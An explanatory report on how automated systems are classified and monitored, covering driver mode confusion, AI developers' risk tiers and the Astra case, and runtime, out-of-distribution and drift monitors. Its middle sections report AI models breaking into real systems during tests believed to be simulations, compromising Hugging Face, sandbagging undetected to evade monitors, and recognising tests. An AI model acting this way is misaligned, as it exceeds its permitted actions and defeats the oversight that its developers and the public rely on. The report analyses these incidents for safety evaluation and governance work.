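Several studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. In a simulator study in the government review, drivers who had learned about the car's displays beforehand also took over faster. Owning the car seems to teach drivers less, since two studies in the same review found that owners of cars with Level 2 systems knew no more about the systems' limits than people who had never owned one.

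Training helps pilots, but it has limits. In the Brazilian survey, 53 per cent of pilots with more than 12,000 flight hours reported no mode confusion in the past year, against 12 per cent of pilots with fewer than 4,000. Experience probably helps, although senior pilots may also be less willing to admit confusion or less likely to recognise it. Airline pilots have far more training than anyone proposes for drivers, yet many still cannot explain some of their aircraft's less common behaviour. Training also cannot cover a function that the manual omits, as Boeing's manual omitted MCAS.

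#### Monitoring the driver

Some cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The BMW's hands-off mode is available only while its camera detects this. Such a system can limit the harm from mode confusion, because the car can warn a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 and picks up a phone. But it can't detect the mistaken belief itself, so it would miss a driver who watches the road while wrongly expecting the car to steer round the next bend. A 2018 road study by Banks and colleagues found frequent mode confusion among drivers who were alert and well motivated to stay in control.

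Steering-wheel sensors are a weaker check because they register force on the wheel wherever the driver is looking. They have had limited success in measuring engagement, according to the Department for Transport's review. Several studies in the review recommend changes to driver monitoring, but the review describes no test of whether monitoring reduces mode errors.

#### Fewer modes

A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. Boeing researchers have proposed a design with seven. Its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "climb" or "left turn", so that pilots don't have to memorise separate rules for each mode. Rosenkrans describes the design as a concept for a future aircraft, so it offers no evidence from airline service.

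A 2018 driving experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues provides some support. It compared driving that alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 with driving that used only Level 2, and people made more mode errors when they had both. The second mode gave drivers something to confuse Level 2 with, even though the Level 2 system itself was no worse. A carmaker that adds a Level 3 mode therefore has to consider both whether that mode is safe in its approved conditions and how many extra mistakes drivers will make after the car has returned to Level 2.

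## Do AI developers' deployment tiers match what their models can do?

AI developers have weeks, specialist staff and large sets of tests to classify a new model, but they often still cannot tell which risk tier it belongs in. When unsure, they have tended to choose the higher tier. This guards against underrating a model, as long as the tier's safeguards work and the classification comes early enough to matter.

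### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

In most developers' safety frameworks, the developer names a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and tests each new model for that ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to have the safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog that gives their own views.

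The thresholds describe harm that people could do with a model, and nobody can test that harm directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic can test a model's knowledge of biology or support a laboratory trial, but it still has to judge whether the results mean that someone could produce a working weapon.

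| Developer | Tiers | Dangers covered | What a tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a threshold for each danger | chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | present safeguards at least, plus published plans and risk assessments |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
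| Google DeepMind | tracked and critical capability levels | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | at a critical level, tighter security and a safety review before release |

Anthropic's row describes version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. At Google DeepMind's critical levels, a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Its tracked levels cover less extreme risks. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

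The same ability can therefore raise a model's tier at one company but not at another. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can break into well-protected systems unaided, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic reserves the policy for the gravest catastrophes and deals with other harms elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that there is an argument for this but thinks that in practice the company has to treat cyberattacks as a core risk.

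All three frameworks also classify a whole model, whereas the FDA's proposed grid would classify each function of a medical device. A developer can partly offset this broader classification by restricting particular uses of a model, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

### Choosing the higher tier when in doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third of its sets of safeguards. ASL-3 added programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, as it had done for earlier models, but it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

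Anthropic (2026) has since called this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

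The case for choosing the higher tier resembles Chow's rule for when a machine should decline to answer. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost c and would prevent an expected loss of L from a dangerous model. The developer should choose the higher tier whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is greater than c/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the developer should choose the higher tier at any probability above 1 per cent.

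A higher tier assigned as a precaution is weak evidence of what a model can do, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement. If twenty models each had a 5 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold, about nineteen would be below it, but the developer would still have been right to put all twenty in the higher tier.

The reasoning works best when safeguards cost little. Anthropic says it could apply ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. If the next tier meant a long pause costing a fifth of the possible loss, the pause would be justified only if the probability of that loss exceeded 20 per cent, and the developer would have a strong motive to produce a lower estimate.

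A developer can also change a tier's requirements. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the tier's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing illustrates that a tier's name guarantees little when the same organisation defines the tier, applies it and has to meet it.

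### Astra

OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about Astra, a model it was still developing. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

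The caution proved justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark for developing attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. The rating still involved some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number.

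#### What caused the pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the company's reinforcement learning for its latest models, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause followed a separate incident in July, when other OpenAI models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, so it should not be credited to the Critical tier. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

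Because of the tier, OpenAI paused the non-compliant work and began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. Automated detectors look for signs of unauthorised activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If a case looks like a serious breach, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities.

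On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that combined safeguards across training and release, but it classified and released Astra under the existing framework.

#### The conditions of release

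OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. To limit misuse by everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that check for misuse, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

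The layers matter because none is reliable alone. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers have to catch those attempts, but they also stop some legitimate work, which OpenAI warned customers to expect even on tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

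Astra's tier matched what the model could do fairly well by the time of release, but less well during development. The Critical tier is supposed to govern how OpenAI builds a model, but OpenAI could not test Astra until it had built much of it, so a tier that governs training has to rest partly on a forecast. Some of the work evidently went on without the required safeguards, since OpenAI had to pause it.

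### How Anthropic replaced its fixed tiers

Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to introducing corresponding safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The policy implied that Anthropic would stop training or release if it could not do so. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them later.

Some early thresholds turned out to be too low. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead.

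The thresholds for automating AI research were harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling out this ability with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a higher one.

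Version 3.0 made several larger changes:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Future safeguards | set by AI Safety Levels | a strong argument that risk is low, recommended for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | an implied commitment to pause | a commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Assessment of risk | tied to thresholds | a Risk Report every three to six months |
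| Goals for improvement | required safeguards for the next level | a public, non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on might make the world less safe.

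It kept its existing safeguards and promised to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched.

#### One threshold, revised twice

The remaining threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write such a rule. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress itself. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. The difference is large because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

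In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but a shortage of computing power halved it. The overall pace would be unchanged, and the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and speeds up. This rule is coherent, but it no longer measures only what a model can do. Two companies with identical models could be on different sides of it because one could buy more chips.

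Within months, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

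Deciding by forecast lets the developer prepare before the model exists, which Astra's classification did not. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can check a test. Deciding by forecast also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's rules on outside review, which refer to a model that crosses the threshold.

### Reports or fixed tiers?

A Risk Report can describe a situation that a fixed tier would oversimplify. In it, Anthropic has to explain what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. The report must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and it can admit that risk across the industry is high even while the company carries on with its work. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund describe this as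 a perverse incentive not to declare the threshold crossed.

They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely. They judged it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not keep in practice. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and a footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

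The main objection is that the policy requires no action after a bad report. A pause would have been a costly public signal that could have prompted governments to act, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not properly assess it, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests a review.

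Voluntary reviews have been useful so far. Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's verdict on the August report was more favourable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic released a newer model within days.

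The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, according to a blog post on the report's security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models were officially under ASL-3 protection during that time, so the tier's label would have hidden the failure. Anthropic has also reported success on one of its voluntary goals, which was to match outside volunteers at finding weaknesses in those classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for this and judged in October, about three months early, that it had met the goal.

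Reports therefore explain risk better than fixed tiers do, but are worse at forcing a response. A developer could combine the two by attaching a modest, definite consequence to each finding, such as requiring an outside review before release whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A review would burden the developer much less than a pause, so the developer would have less reason to deny that the threshold applied.

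Most frameworks leave such consequences vague. In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept, or specified which capabilities would make them stop development. The assessment came before Anthropic's rewrite. It also scored only the documents, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

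### Why a test result may not carry over to use

Even a precise threshold has limited use if the test for it is inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models perform in practice.

#### Better prompts, better tools and more time

A model's ability depends partly on how people use it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the tests had probably underestimated the model's ability only slightly. Its first policy had also called for a sixfold safety margin in computing power between the models it tested and the threshold, but the tests in one field were not designed to establish that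 margin. Anthropic later dropped the figure because the science of testing could not support it.

Extra attempts can make a model much more likely to succeed at a dangerous task at least once. If it succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, a developer who runs the task ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a determined user who runs it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gap may be smaller, but a test that stops after ten attempts is still weak evidence about what a well-funded user could do.

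Longer tasks create a similar problem. An agent that runs for days has more chances both to make a serious mistake and to recover from one. The products built on a model also change after the model is classified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release on 3 September, gained an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Adding the appendix was sensible, because an assessment of a model that answers requests does not automatically cover an agent that runs continuously.

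#### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a better rating than it deserves. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But the results make any low rating less reliable if it depends on a model trying its best. They don't cast doubt on Astra's own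 Critical rating, because deliberate underperformance would make a model look less capable than it is.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave both models very difficult tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI later warned that the absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

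#### Tests that were not simulations

In several tests in 2026, the reverse happened. Staff classed an environment as simulated or isolated, but the models could reach real systems and broke into some of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports cyber incidents at every major AI developer. Anthropic described four of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

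These are clear cases of regime misclassification. A rule that lets a model attack a simulated company is sound, but staff applied it to real companies. The models also treated the companies as simulated and discounted evidence to the contrary. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless and misaligned, even though people had supplied the false information. So an instruction such as "this is only a test" can itself be dangerous if a model gives it more weight than what it observes.

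OpenAI's monitoring had a related gap. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which models used tools, and the incident happened during an evaluation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A test of dangerous abilities is riskier than ordinary use because nobody yet knows what the model can do, so it needs strong containment.

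### Which actions need approval?

The company or person using an AI agent sets the rule for which actions it may take on a particular computer without asking, and this rule is finer than the underlying model's tier. A coding agent, for example, might read files freely but need approval to change them or run a command. Most coding agents also offer a setting that approves nearly every action.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are more likely to approve all its actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

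Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each action and started watching for trouble. That may be a good use of their attention, because a person who has to approve every trivial step will soon approve without reading. But like a pilot supervising an autopilot, they may notice a problem too late. The figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

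Automatic approval for a whole session treats reading a file and deleting a database alike, although the deletion is not easy to undo. A user could get most of the convenience by approving reversible actions in advance and having the software ask before taking any others. This works only if the software can tell which actions are reversible, which can be difficult because a command that looks routine may have effects elsewhere.

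Developers increasingly let another AI system make these decisions. OpenAI tested what Astra did after an automated reviewer refused one of its actions. Stopping or looking for a safer way to do the task was acceptable. Retrying a similar command or exploiting a weakness in the reviewer's settings counted as a failure. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in these tests.

OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour can also pause a task. A person using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then have to review the action before it continues, while a task running through OpenAI's interface for software developers stops. The same action can therefore be handled differently depending on how the customer reached the model. Stopping is safer if the monitor is right. Asking the user preserves more legitimate work, but the user must judge the flagged action, perhaps hours into a task they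 have not been following.

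## How is a wrong classification discovered, and how long does it take?

The fastest methods of discovering a wrong classification examine a system's inputs, and slower ones examine the results of its decisions. A monitor can flag an unfamiliar image in a fraction of a second, but a hospital may need a year or more to learn that it should never have let the system handle some kinds of patient. An operator needs both methods, because a system can perform well on unfamiliar inputs and badly on familiar ones.

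| Method | What goes in | What raises the alarm | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | the current input and sensor readings | a reading outside set limits, or an input unlike the training data | seconds or less |
| Drift test | a batch of recent inputs or outputs | a large difference from an earlier batch | days to weeks |
| Later outcomes | the machine's answers and what happened next | more mistakes than expected | days to years |
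| Shadow running | answers that nobody acts on | disagreement with the real decision or outcome | weeks to months |
| Expert review | a sample of finished cases | a reviewer who finds a mistake | weeks to months |
| Incident reports | accounts from staff, users or companies | a serious event, or several similar ones | days to years |
| Outside investigation | recordings, documents, interviews, new tests | usually an accident or a run of complaints | months to years |

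### Monitors that judge each input

The simplest runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the written limits of an operational design domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that flew on a drone standing in for an air taxi. A program looked for people on the landing pad so that the aircraft could abandon the landing if the program found any. The monitor checked that the drone was 20 to 50 metres up, flew no faster than 10 metres per second, kept its camera within 10 degrees of vertical and stayed inside a permitted area.

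A second monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, contrast and number of edges, and compared them with those of the training images. The software accepted the program's answer only if neither monitor raised an alarm.

Checking each property separately would miss odd combinations, so the team used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how properties vary together. Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. If x and y are an image's brightness and edge count, in standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average on brightness and two below on edge count has a distance of 6.3, even though each property is just as far from its average as before.

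Torens and colleagues then deliberately exceeded the limits. Over twelve flights they took 6,993 images, some from 80 metres up, some at 15 metres per second, some with the camera tilted by 45 degrees and some through layers of sticky tape. They concluded that monitoring the domain can improve both performance and safety. However, they used mannequins instead of people on the ground and flew only in daylight and good weather. A stricter cut-off should make the remaining answers more reliable, but it leaves the aircraft without an answer more often.

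The team set the monitor's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, and the monitor will enforce them even if they are wrong. It would not have raised an alarm when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, because those streets were inside the approved domain.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a 2022 attempt to learn a system's safe operating conditions from its behaviour. A monitor watches a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave those conditions. The developers search for cases where the prediction is wrong and use them to improve the monitor. The method does not require access to the model's internals, but it can learn only from situations the developers manage to produce.

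In 2023, a proof of concept tested on Synthia, a collection of computer-generated street scenes, distinguished inputs inside the training domain from those outside it with 100 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence that the method would work on real roads, where a departure from the training domain may be subtle and nobody has labelled it.

*Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a catalogue of known situations that experts write as logical formulas. If a situation satisfies none of the formulas, the car treats it as new and records the sensor data for experts to study. An engineer can see exactly why the car classed a situation as known. But the formulas can describe only what their vocabulary includes. In the paper's simulated example, the vocabulary included only lanes and cars, so a flooded lane or a row of cones would not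 have counted as new.

### How many alarms are genuine?

When the danger is rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those moments but raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the others. About 91 per cent of its alarms will be false.

| Out of 100,000 moments | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
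| Inside the domain | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only about one in 20,000 moments without an alarm is outside the domain.

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what an alarm does. A hospital that sends flagged scans to a doctor would refer about a dozen for each genuine case, which may be worthwhile. A driverless car that checked once a second would have about 36 false alarms an hour, and stopping for each would be dangerous. Requiring three alarms in a row before the car reacts would remove nearly all false alarms if they were independent, but if low sun causes one, it will probably cause the next two.

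### Can a machine recognise what it has never seen?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder than monitoring speed or altitude, because the detector has to recognise kinds of input that its designers never listed. Many detectors rely on a classifier's uncertainty, or on how far an input lies from the training data in the classifier's internal representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be uncertain about a blurred cat, which is familiar, and label a fox as a dog with high confidence. Larger models and more training data did not remove this mismatch.

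Detectors also reveal little about what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several on a standard set of small photographs. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so an operator would know that something was wrong without knowing whether to clean the lens or retrain the model. Pictures altered slightly to fool the classifier scored closer to the familiar ones than pictures of butterflies did, so a dangerous change can score as milder than a harmless one.

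#### Why no detector works everywhere

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a theorem that the group first published in 2022. It considers a detector that learns only from familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The task is *learnable* if some method, given enough examples, can get as close as one likes to the best achievable error, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar data are. The paper proves that the task is not learnable when the data are unrestricted.

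A detector cannot reliably tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when the two can look the same. Suppose half of the familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones are identical grey images. A detector that treats grey images as familiar misclassifies half of the unfamiliar inputs, and one that treats them as unfamiliar misclassifies half of the familiar inputs.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Error if it accepts grey images | Error if it rejects them |
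|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The right choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The training examples contain no such inputs and would be the same in both rows, so collecting more examples does not help.

Detection can fail even without the overlap, because any finite set of examples has gaps between them where unfamiliar inputs could lie. Fang and colleagues prove that, for common kinds of model, detection remains impossible in general if the number of possible inputs is infinite. It becomes possible if the number is finite and the model is flexible enough. It is also possible if there are finitely many candidates for the familiar data and, for each candidate, a single rule does nearly as well as possible on both that data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might come with it.

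Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within that distance of an example already seen, since it must be familiar, and rejects the rest. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, the designer can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough. Otherwise the detector eventually becomes reliable, but nobody can say in advance when.

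Collecting enough examples can still be impossible. Suppose familiar inputs span 100 units on every measurement, and each example covers the inputs that are within one unit of it on every measurement. Fifty well-placed examples cover one measurement and 2,500 cover two, but ten measurements need almost 100 quadrillion. A photograph has millions of pixels, each one a measurement, so practical detectors depend on real images varying much less than they could.

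*GradPCA* (2025) includes a related theorem that every detector does no better than guessing on some kind of unfamiliar data. Detectors can still be useful despite these results, and many do well on standard tests. But a detector that catches one kind of change may miss another, so an operator should list the changes it expects and test the detector on each, as Torens and colleagues did with their sticky tape.

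Detectors can also help monitor language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which check another model's behaviour for signs of misalignment. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text increased the share of failures caught, by 7 percentage points on average, and helped on every dataset but one. All the methods worked better with larger models, but according to the paper they still have a lot of room for improvement.

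### Tests for drift

A drift test compares a batch of recent cases with an earlier batch, so it can reveal a change that no single case would. It can examine inputs, such as patients' ages, or outputs, such as the share of patients a model classifies as high-risk. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* reports that medical inputs can change because of new patients, equipment, working practices or computer systems. The article also describes a US government programme to automate detecting such changes.

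The speed of a drift test depends on the size of the change. In the earlier example, the machine handled common cases better than a person and unusual ones worse, so the person became the better choice once unusual cases exceeded 11.8 per cent. Suppose unusual cases come with blurred images, which software can count. The hospital has 200 cases a day, of which 20 normally have blurred images, and sets the alarm at 33 blurred cases.

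| True share of blurred images | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.3% | about a year, and the alarm is false |
| 12% | about 4% | about four weeks |
| 20% | about 91% | about a day |

The test quickly finds the change that matters most. But a hospital that ran fifty such tests on different features would have about one false alarm a week, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

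A change in a model's outputs can also reveal a wrong classification. When COVID-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

Drift tests cannot show whether the machine's answers are still right. Inputs may look the same while the correct answer changes, for instance if a new strain of an infection no longer responds to the usual drug. Inputs can also change without making the answers wrong. In 2024, Kore and colleagues tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from a period that included the arrival of COVID-19. They found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed, and that detecting a change depended heavily on the number of images.

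A hospital that runs no such tests may take a long time to notice that a model's performance has declined. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that the decline can go unnoticed for months.

### Waiting for outcomes

The most direct test of an assignment is to compare the machine's answers with what happened afterwards, but detecting rare failures this way takes many cases. Suppose the machine fails on average once in 10,000 cases in a category the operator has handed over. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is 0.9999 to the power of n. After 10,000 cases it is still 37 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent only after about 30,000.

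| Who is counting | Time to reach 30,000 known outcomes |
|---|---|
| one hospital with 100 cases a day | 10 months |
| the same hospital, if it learns a third of the outcomes | 2½ years |
| twenty such hospitals together, with every outcome | 15 days |

An operator who had accepted that rate would need about 90,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the true rate was twice as high, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

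#### Outcomes that never arrive

Operators never learn the outcome of many decisions. A patient whom the machine wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, get better without treatment or die at home. If the machine wrongly sends 20 patients home and only eight come back, a hospital that counts the other 12 as successes will record 40 per cent of its mistakes.

When the machine refers a patient, a doctor examines them and finds out whether the referral was necessary, but nobody examines a patient whom the machine clears. False alarms therefore appear in the records, while many misses do not. A hospital that adjusts the rule to fit its records may keep reducing false alarms without noticing the additional misses this causes.

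Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was correct. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records then show that only ten of the 100 got worse, so the alarm appears to have been right about ten patients when it was right about 50. A new model trained on these records would predict a fairly low risk for such patients.

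In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from patients' records to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Doctors had considered these patients to be in such danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

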